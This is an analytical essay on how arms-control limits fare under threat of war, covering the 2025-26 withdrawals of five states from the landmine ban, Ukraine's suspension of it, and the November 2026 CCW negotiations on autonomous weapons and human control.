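- Visibility of breaches: can an enemy detect a breach, and tell a deliberate one from an accident, before it has to respond?
- Exposure to retaliation: can the victim or its allies make a breach costly, and does the government considering one expect to last long enough to pay?
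- Fit with military preferences: do the services that would use the weapon want it? Their budgets, exercises and promotions are better evidence than their official statements.
- Terms of exit: may a state leave lawfully, how much notice must it give, and can it leave during a war?

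## Leaving a treaty under threat: the landmine ban since 2025

The submarine protocol of 1936 had no time limit and no procedure for leaving it. A navy that found the rules too restrictive could break them or claim an exception, but its government could not lawfully withdraw. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, allows withdrawal. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026. All five feared a Russian attack, though none was at war. Ukraine, which Russia had already invaded, announced that it had suspended the convention instead.

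### How a state leaves the Ottawa Convention

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. Armies lay these mines to slow soldiers on foot and to keep them from clearing a way through anti-tank mines, which the convention does not ban. Many stay live for decades after a war. In the treaty text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Each party must also destroy its stocks within four years. Parties cannot attach reservations, so no government could keep a right to use mines against an enemy that used them first, as Britain had kept such a right for gas in 1930.

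Governments wrote the convention outside the CCW, where the need for consensus had produced only modest limits on mines (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Austria drafted a complete ban. In June 1997, 97 of the 156 states at a conference in Brussels endorsed that aim, according to a history on a Bulgarian government website, and 122 states signed the finished treaty in December. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

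Article 20 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention sets the terms for leaving. A state must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later. If the state is "engaged in an armed conflict" at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

Suppose Russia had attacked Finland in November 2025, four months after Finland gave notice of withdrawal, and the war was still going on when the notice period ended in January 2026. The convention would have bound Finland until the fighting stopped. A government that wants mines for a coming war therefore has to give notice at least six months before the war starts.

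Drafters include exit clauses mainly to persuade states to join. A government that gives up a weapon cannot know who will threaten it in thirty years, and a right to leave makes the promise less risky. Finland and Poland did not join until 2012, and they might never have joined a treaty without an exit clause. Such a clause also prevents disputes over whether a state may leave. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and lawyers can dispute both points for years. A notice period gives the other parties time to change the government's mind or prepare for its departure.

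Drafters have made different choices about war.

| Treaty | Notice required | Position of a state at war |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine protocol (1936) | No exit clause | Bound |
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | One year | Bound until peace, if it gave notice during the war |
| CCW (1980) | One year | Bound until the conflict ends |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Free to leave |
| Ottawa Convention (1997) | Six months | Bound until the conflict ends |
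| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Six months | Bound until the conflict ends |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the easiest of these treaties for a state at war to leave. A government need only declare that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. No state has done so, which suggests that states stay in that treaty for reasons other than a strict exit clause.

### The five withdrawals

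The Baltic states gave notice together, and Finland and Poland followed within two months.

| State | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

No state had left the convention before these withdrawals. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes them as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

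The UN Secretary-General forwards each state's withdrawal letter to the other parties in a formal notice. In the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), Estonia wrote that Russia's war on Ukraine posed an "existential threat" to neighbouring states, and called its own withdrawal "a limited and proportionate response". In the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), Latvia stressed that it had kept the ban for 20 years and had destroyed the last of its stock in 2010. It now thought that anti-personnel mines, combined with other weapons, strengthened its defences in a way no alternative could. Finland's letter, in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), was the shortest. It cited the need to prepare for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare" and did not name Russia.

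Lithuania gave the fullest military reasons. It expected the mines to slow an invading army, reinforce its lines of barriers, and wear down enemy soldiers through fear. It also pointed out that Ukraine's membership in the treaty had not stopped Russia from mining Ukrainian territory (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025).

Poland had told the other parties in June that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". This is an argument from reciprocity, but the convention never depended on reciprocity. Russia was already outside it when Poland ratified in 2012, but Poland had since come to think war more likely. In parliament, 413 deputies voted to leave and 15 voted against (Bereziuk, *Poland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*).

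Lithuania had already left the convention banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and later kill civilians. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the withdrawal, the first from that treaty, took effect on 6 March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it.

### Buying the mines back

In October 2026 Finland announced that it would restart domestic production of anti-personnel mines and make a million of them, with production due to begin in 2028 (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). It had destroyed about that many by the end of 2015. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers, according to figures from the charity Norwegian People's Aid in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Together, the two countries' plans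 amount to more than a quarter of the roughly 55 million mines that 94 states had destroyed under the convention, a total that Global Rift takes from the campaigners' 2026 report.

Raymond Johansen, who heads Norwegian People's Aid, says anti-personnel mines have very little use in modern war and that almost all their victims are civilians. The governments leaving the treaty disagree with him about the mines' usefulness. The dense Russian minefields that slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023 support the governments' view, but Russia also used anti-tank mines, artillery and drones, so it is hard to tell how much the anti-personnel mines added. As with submarines and night bombing, governments have acted on what their armed forces believe about a weapon's value.

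Because the convention bans possession as well as use, leaving it did not immediately give any country mines. Finland will have waited about two years from its withdrawal to the start of production, and six from the invasion of Ukraine to its first new mine. The 1936 rules restricted only how submarines were used, so a navy that had submarines could abandon the rules immediately.

### Ukraine's suspension

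Ukraine first announced on 29 June 2025 that it would withdraw from the treaty, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). But a withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended, when Ukraine would need the mines least.

On 18 July Ukraine instead sent the UN a single sentence, which the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) contains in full. It said Ukraine had decided "to suspend the operation" of the mine ban convention from 17 July, in accordance with the Vienna Convention. Ukraine did not say which article it relied on and gave no reasons. In a statement that Global Rift quotes, its foreign ministry has argued that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

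The Vienna Convention allows states to suspend a treaty on only a few grounds. The treaty may permit it, or all the parties may agree, but neither applies here. A serious breach by another party can also justify suspension, but Russia is not a party to the landmine ban, and this ground does not extend to rules that protect people in humanitarian treaties.

The closest legal ground is a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can invoke one only if nobody foresaw the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform. Ukraine can fairly say that when it ratified in 2005 it did not expect a full-scale invasion by a neighbour that had promised to respect its borders. But the drafters foresaw that parties might be at war, since they wrote a clause about it. Ukraine's obligation not to use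 mines is also the same as before, although obeying it has become far more dangerous. Even a state with a good case must give its reasons and allow three months for objections, unless the matter is especially urgent.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that pushed for the treaty, called the suspension "unlawful under the treaty" in its annual report, Landmine Monitor (2025). According to UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), the coalition argued that the ban is "clearly intended to apply during armed conflict" because the drafters took the phrase "any circumstances" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it had an established meaning. It also argued that the treaty's bar on reservations rules out exemptions that a state grants itself. Canada, the UN and several legal experts also reject the suspension, according to Global Rift.

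These objections look right, because if a state at war could suspend the convention by sending a letter, the clause that delays its withdrawal would have no purpose. The International Law Commission used the same reasoning to exclude pleas of necessity under treaties meant for times of abnormal peril. Ukraine has not revived Kriegsraison, however, since it claims that treaty law permits the suspension, not that its survival outranks the law.

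Ukraine may also have breached the convention before suspending it. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, which the convention forbids its parties to acquire. The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had been using such mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report. Among the states in this history that set a limit aside, Ukraine had one of the best claims to be fighting for its existence, and its enemy had never accepted the ban and was using mines extensively. Those facts bear on how harshly anyone should judge Ukraine, but they do not make the suspension lawful.

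### Failure or orderly exit?

The five states stayed in the landmine ban for years after the danger from Russia rose. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and they did not give notice of withdrawal until the summer of 2025. It is harder to dispute that the ban failed under threat, because Norway is the only one of the six NATO members sharing a land border with Russia that is still in the convention.

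The other reading is that the law worked. The five states left openly and by the proper procedure, and almost everyone else stayed. With Lebanon joining in 2026, membership fell only from 166 to 162. But most of the remaining parties face no threat of invasion, so their membership, though valuable, is little evidence of what they would do under threat. Lebanon is a more interesting case because it joined during an armed conflict, although a country with many old minefields may gain more from the ban and the clearance help that comes with it than it gives up.

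Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the mine-clearing charity MAG. About 84 per cent were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use may have contributed, but the five withdrawals from the treaty can hardly have done so, since three took effect in the last week of 2025 and the others in 2026. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a party to the treaty, accounted for about half of the casualties. Many of those in Syria occurred after the fighting, as people returned to mined land.

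The record of who lays mines is better evidence. The 2026 report found new mine use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve other countries. Campaigners have also accused Cambodia, a party to the treaty, of laying mines on its border with Thailand, which Cambodia denies. The report found no use by any of the five departing states, although all five have given up the promise not to use mines, and Finland and Poland plan to acquire them again.

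There are some signs that the stigma still affects the states that left. Lithuania promised to fence and mark its minefields, record where the mines are, and start clearing them promptly after the fighting stops. Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention required it to explain why it was leaving, but not to make these promises. An older CCW protocol on mines, which still binds Lithuania, already requires most of this. The protocol matters more than the promises because it left the states that withdrew from the convention under a weaker limit, while the US Navy gave its captains no such fallback when it discarded the submarine rules. However, Russia has also accepted the protocol, and Lithuania accuses it of mining Ukraine without regard for civilians.

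Most of the states with the strongest reasons to want mines left the treaty, though it did influence how they left and how long they had to wait for the weapon. This fell short of what the drafters wanted, but the submarine protocol achieved even less in 1939.

### Exit and breach

Unlike the governments of 1939 to 1945, which broke their limits during a war, the five states that left the landmine ban in 2025 did so before any fighting, because they thought fighting might come. The closest older parallel is from 1907, when France and Germany refused to renew the ban on dropping explosives from balloons.

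Breach and exit damage a limit in different ways. When a party breaks a rule and goes unpunished, the other parties learn that the rule is weaker than they thought. When a state leaves lawfully, the remaining parties stay bound by the rule, but the departing state can openly build factories, train troops and sell the weapon, and its neighbours may find it easier to leave too. Poland's defence minister told parliament that his country had acted together with the Baltic states and Finland.

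A state that leaves a treaty under threat is also acting on a forecast of war, which may be wrong. In June 1940 Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on its beaches, but the invasion never came and it did not use the gas. If Britain had been able to leave the Geneva Protocol that summer, and had done so, it would have given up the limit for an attack that did not happen. Finland and Poland may likewise stockpile landmines for a war that never comes, and they will still have left the ban.

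The clause that delays withdrawal in wartime makes early exits more likely, because a government that fears invasion has a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine had not given notice before February 2022, so by the time it wanted the mines it had no lawful way to get them. But without the clause, a state could drop the ban in the middle of a war, when civilians most need it. The drafters of any treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same dilemma.

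## The limits on autonomous weapons that exist in December 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The existing limits are the general laws of war, the duty to review new weapons, national policies, and non-binding declarations and resolutions. Some AI companies also restrict what armies may do with their models, but only by contract. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to consider negotiating a binding protocol. After a week, they agreed only to keep drafting a text, without settling its legal status.

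### The general laws of war

Armies must follow the same rules on distinction, excessive civilian harm and feasible precautions to spare civilians whether they use autonomous weapons or artillery. In September 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts confirmed that these rules apply to autonomous weapons. Its report adds that responsibility cannot pass to the machine, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the UN documents.

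A commander who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians commits a war crime, as he would with a rifle. But if he launches a weapon he has good reason to trust and it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, a court might convict nobody, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The state would still be responsible for any breach of the law, but victims seldom have a court in which they can force it to compensate them.

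### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result, so other states would rarely find out if it breached the protocol by skipping the review. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

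A software update can change what an autonomous weapon recognises as a tank after the weapon has passed its review, whereas a rifle will work in the same way ten years after its review. France and the United States told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states still had to settle how to review modified systems, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

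It is also unclear what a state has to review. The experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. Earlier drafts, such as the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, required a "functionally integrated combination".

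The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this change in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the earlier wording, a military weather station that sent data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon if the battery could fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. Under the new wording, every sensor that could feed such an attack might count as part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review. Sari doubts that the drafters clearly intended this. The group's chair said the two wordings meant the same thing.

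### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them. The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or request further instructions from an operator.

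Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a crewed ship.

The directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review, though not the legal one, in a case of urgent military need, and a war for survival is the clearest example of such a need. An official who ignored the directive could face discipline or see a programme cancelled, but a foreign government would have no legal ground for complaint. The department can also rewrite the directive. It must report any change to Congress within 30 days but does not need Congress's approval.

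### Declarations and resolutions

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states commit to carrying out legal reviews, testing their systems, having senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding, so a state that ignores these commitments risks only criticism.

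UN General Assembly resolutions on this subject are also recommendations. In resolution 80/57 the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee called on them to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states voted in favour and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

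Such limits can have some effect even though they lack legal force. In 1945 the United States did not use gas in the Pacific war, partly because of a presidential promise, though a promise is easier to withdraw than a treaty obligation.

### Three wordings of human control

Nearly every government agrees that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about how much. They express this disagreement in the adjectives they attach to "control" and "judgment."

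Suppose a commander launches twenty drones to cut off the enemy's supplies. They will search a hundred square kilometres behind the front for two hours and dive on any military truck they recognise. Jamming will cut the radio link, so nobody can approve or stop an attack after launch. The area includes several villages, and some of the farmers drive old army trucks.

Many campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control". It has no agreed definition, but its supporters usually mean that a person understands the weapon, knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the particular attack, and can intervene in time. On that reading, the commander would not be allowed to launch the drones, because he doesn't know which trucks they will find or who will be near them. He might be allowed to send them along one stretch of road just after a reconnaissance flight had seen a convoy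 there.

The American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", lets the commander make his judgment before the launch. The United States has argued that the right level varies and need not include manual control of each strike. The commander could go ahead if the drones had passed their tests and reviews, he had good intelligence that nearly all the trucks were military, and he did not expect excessive civilian harm. The farmers' presence would make the decision harder but would not rule out the attack.

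The CCW experts' drafts included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This standard would permit the launch in an empty desert, but over the villages it would probably require a smaller area, less time or a working radio link. The phrase does not specify who decides what the context requires, and in wartime that will usually be the commander's own side. At a consultation in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will, one delegation wanted to ban systems that did not allow for either meaningful human control or the context-appropriate kind, as if the two standards were interchangeable.

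The report that the experts adopted in September requires "control and human judgment", which Italy's delegate said people may exercise directly or indirectly. States should set suitable limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and should make it possible to deactivate the weapon where feasible. A commander who let a weapon operate for two hours over a hundred square kilometres would have to justify those limits, but the text sets no maximum for either. Chamberlain's 1938 standard of "reasonable care" also lacked a numerical limit. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, which would weaken the common standard further.

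The Red Cross has proposed a clearer rule, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. Under this rule, the commander could not send his drones over the villages at all. Like the Dutch and Japanese proposal on bombing in 1923, it is clearer but would also require armies to give up more.

### From "elements" to a proposed protocol

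In 2023 the CCW's parties told their experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, according to the United Nations (2025). The experts adopted the elements on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted that the text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and its clear language on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

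Supporters of a treaty, including Human Rights Watch in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), still thought the elements were enough to begin negotiating. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, 66 of them parties to the CCW, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

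In October seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable. The United States replied in a paper on 4 November, asking for a non-binding text.

| Proposal | What states would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
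|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### The review conference

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Russia had used procedure to delay the CCW before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other states restricted observers, so the whole annual meeting took place informally. The 2026 talks also went ahead informally, without observers such as the European Union, and the states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

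Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW requires consensus, and the majority gradually gave up its wording to reach it. The fullest account of the closed meetings is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

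| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same mixture without that presumption |
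| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates heard that its representatives had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the final document does not name the states that objected. But *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises press accounts that also report that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. The chair announced the agreement at about 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November.

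The adopted text, document CCW/CONF.VII/11, gives the experts until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and leaves open what kind of instrument it will be. The instrument is to specify how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. The experts must also consider whether the laws need further development. 日本時事新聞 found that the text calls on the experts to recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol, so Politico's report that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument is slightly misleading. The experts must agree on their recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it.

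The new mandate goes a little further than the old one because the experts are now to write an instrument rather than just its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

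### What each side wanted and why

The United States argues that states can update a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it at once without waiting for ratifications. It also argues that autonomy used well can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The history of submarine warfare supports the argument for updating, because the rules of the 1930s stayed fixed while navies armed their merchant ships and equipped them with radios. But states could also easily loosen a non-binding text in a crisis. The American forces also want these weapons, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

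Russia says the laws of war already fully cover autonomous weapons, and that it sees no convincing case for restricting them in advance. It also expects these weapons to do less harm to civilians. This is possible, since a machine does not fire out of fear or revenge, but it depends on whether the weapon can distinguish civilians from soldiers in battle.

China has taken a middle position. It told the September meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW but wanted a mandate acceptable to all. In a 2022 paper it had proposed banning only a narrow class of lethal weapons that, among other traits, act without any human control throughout their task and cannot be switched off. The best argument for such a narrow ban is that the major powers might accept it. It would also require them to give up very little, because few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop.

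Ukraine did not vote against the October resolution, but it has the most urgent military reason to stay free to use autonomous weapons. In January 2023 the Associated Press quoted Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, calling fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine is fighting a larger invader whose jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots. If Ukraine accepted a ban that Russia refused, it would give up a weapon that Russia could still use.

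The seven states' strongest argument is that more discussion will not settle the remaining disputes. In their joint paper, they called for dealing with these in negotiations instead of debating them all again. Austria also warned that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that some of these states softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

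The Red Cross argues that a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot know that his attack will be lawful. It therefore wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It also wants to ban those that target people. It regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity, but called the large majority in favour of negotiations a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots argues that armies are already deploying such weapons, so each year of delay puts more civilians at risk and makes it harder to agree on limits. Before the conference, it urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol.

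Several American allies were also wary of binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted them. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol.

### Consensus in the CCW or a treaty elsewhere

The CCW's parties last agreed on a new protocol in 2003. After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to seek them outside the CCW. Governments had negotiated the landmine ban that way, and it opened for signature fourteen months after Canada invited them to begin. In 2017 a majority at the UN adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

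Singapore's delegate gave the main argument for staying in the CCW at the September meeting, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons did not join. South Africa wanted negotiations to begin but warned against moving them out of the CCW, because separate forums could deepen the divisions. The CCW also brings together military, legal and technical experts from rival powers, which a treaty conference of like-minded states could not do.

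However, consensus secures less than this argument suggests, because Russia could approve a protocol in Geneva and never ratify it. In May 2026, 111 of the 128 parties to the CCW were parties to its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Consensus does give the major powers control over the wording, and they have used it to remove most of what the other states wanted.

A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter and come sooner. It might discourage companies in member states from making parts for these weapons, and might stigmatize the weapons even among states that do not join. Its weak point would be states that border a power that has not joined. Poland's objection to the landmine ban, that disarmament could not be one-sided, would apply equally to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

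Panama suggested a route between the two. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, to which all states must be invited. Russia could not stop the conference from meeting. But it could argue that it would still have a veto over the protocol, because Article 8 provides for adopting protocols in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

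## Why limits on autonomous weapons might fail in a war for survival

Suppose that states do agree on a rule, in the CCW or elsewhere, and that one of them then starts losing a war. The record of submarines and bombing supports a pessimistic forecast, which runs as follows:

1. In a major war, states tend to abandon a limit that is militarily costly, unclear and hard to check.
2. Limits on autonomous weapons have these properties.
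3. So they will probably fail in a major war.

Of the three properties, the military disadvantage of obeying a limit matters most. It was enough to make the submarine rules fail, even though sinkings were easy to detect without inspectors. If obeying a limit on autonomous weapons puts a country at a severe disadvantage, the forecast could come true even if the rule is clear and breaches are easy to see. Few governments will have much reason to cheat if the disadvantage is small.

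### What people conclude from the submarines

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017) that states had ignored the humanitarian reasons for restricting submarines when the restrictions "compromised combat effectiveness". He suggested that states might ignore the laws of war in general, and not just a single treaty, in the same way once weapons with AI are everywhere.

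In *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), Richard Ryan Bell, a US Army colonel, concludes that war can push nations to abandon established norms in the name of military necessity, so any country developing autonomous weapons will face "immense pressure" to loosen its restrictions against an equally strong enemy. He also concludes that vague principles cannot control a transformative weapon. He opposes a ban and instead wants verifiable rules that define exactly what is allowed. But precise wording will not be enough if pressure makes states break rules they understand, as the United States did in December 1941.

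An optimistic essay published by E-International Relations argues that the law adapted when submarines proved unable to take survivors aboard, and that new rules and norms after two world wars made submarine warfare far more restrained. On this view, states can regulate a weapon after it has entered service. But submarines have made so few attacks since 1945 that the evidence for this restraint is thin. Even if the essay is right, a limit that takes two world wars to settle would come too late for the states fighting them.

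### A drone with a jammed link

A pilot is flying an explosive drone towards a road several kilometres behind the front, using its camera to look for supply trucks. An enemy jammer drowns out the radio link and the picture disappears. If a rule requires a person to approve the target and nobody has, the drone must turn back or crash in a field. If its software can recognise trucks, it could carry on and strike one.

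The rule is much less of a handicap if the pilot has already found a truck and marked it on the screen. The software then only has to keep the truck in view and steer towards it. A person has chosen the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon as defined here. A stricter rule requiring that someone be able to call off the attack until the moment of impact would forbid it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an army sends out 100 drones, jamming cuts the link to 70 of them, and 70 per cent of the drones able to finish their attack hit something.

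| How the drones work | Hits if pilots had marked a target before 50 of the 70 links failed | Hits if they had marked one before only 10 failed |
|---|---|---|
| A person steers to the end | 21 | 21 |
| Software steers to a target a person chose | 56 | 28 |
| Software also chooses targets | 70 | 70 |

If a person must choose every target, this army makes 14 fewer hits in the middle column and 42 fewer in the last. These two figures differ because of how early the jamming starts. The bottom row also rests on a favorable assumption, that software identifies real military trucks as reliably as a pilot does.

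### What the war in Ukraine shows so far

Software that steers a drone to a chosen target is already common, and it seems to work. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated that autonomous navigation raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That July the company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. If a drone loses its link to the pilot, the kit lets it keep following the target the pilot marked.

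*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article in the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that AI-assisted interceptor drones have a success rate of up to 95 per cent and that interceptors account for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills. The 95 per cent figure is a best case, and there is no matching figure for interceptors without the software. Because interceptors attack other drones, their results provide little evidence about whether software can tell a soldier from a civilian.

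The evidence on software that selects targets is thinner. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, has described an attack by ten quadcopters near Bakhmut in about 2024, in which the quadcopters had no link to a human operator. He said of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence so far that fully autonomous weapons have killed soldiers.

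Russia has moved in the same direction. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia began developing autonomous guidance in 2023 and that some of its designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. In September 2026 the Russian news site BFM.ru reported that an adviser to President Zelensky thought Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks for drones. By December Russia was increasingly attacking Kyiv with drones that detect targets automatically, according to a summary of Financial Times reporting by the Ukrainian site vlasti.net. These reports show a trend, but they do not show what share of either army's drones can choose a target.

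People still choose the area and time of an attack and decide in advance what the drone will do if it loses its link. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media. But Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, according to the same article, so it is unclear how widely the ministry's rule applies.

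Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", which is close to what Baldwin predicted about bombing in 1932. Ukraine has faced such a threat since February 2022, but its defence ministry still has a rule against full autonomy. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because steering software already gives Ukraine much of the benefit of full autonomy, the ministry can change its rule at any time, and outsiders cannot easily check whether units obey it.

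Russia is not facing conquest, so existential pressure does not explain its choices. In the Financial Times report, Serhii Beskrestnov, Zelensky's technology adviser, says that when Russian drones are jammed over Kyiv, the standard program keeps them looking for a target until they run out of fuel, while another has them strike anywhere. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, adds his view that electronic warfare cannot bring these drones down or redirect them.

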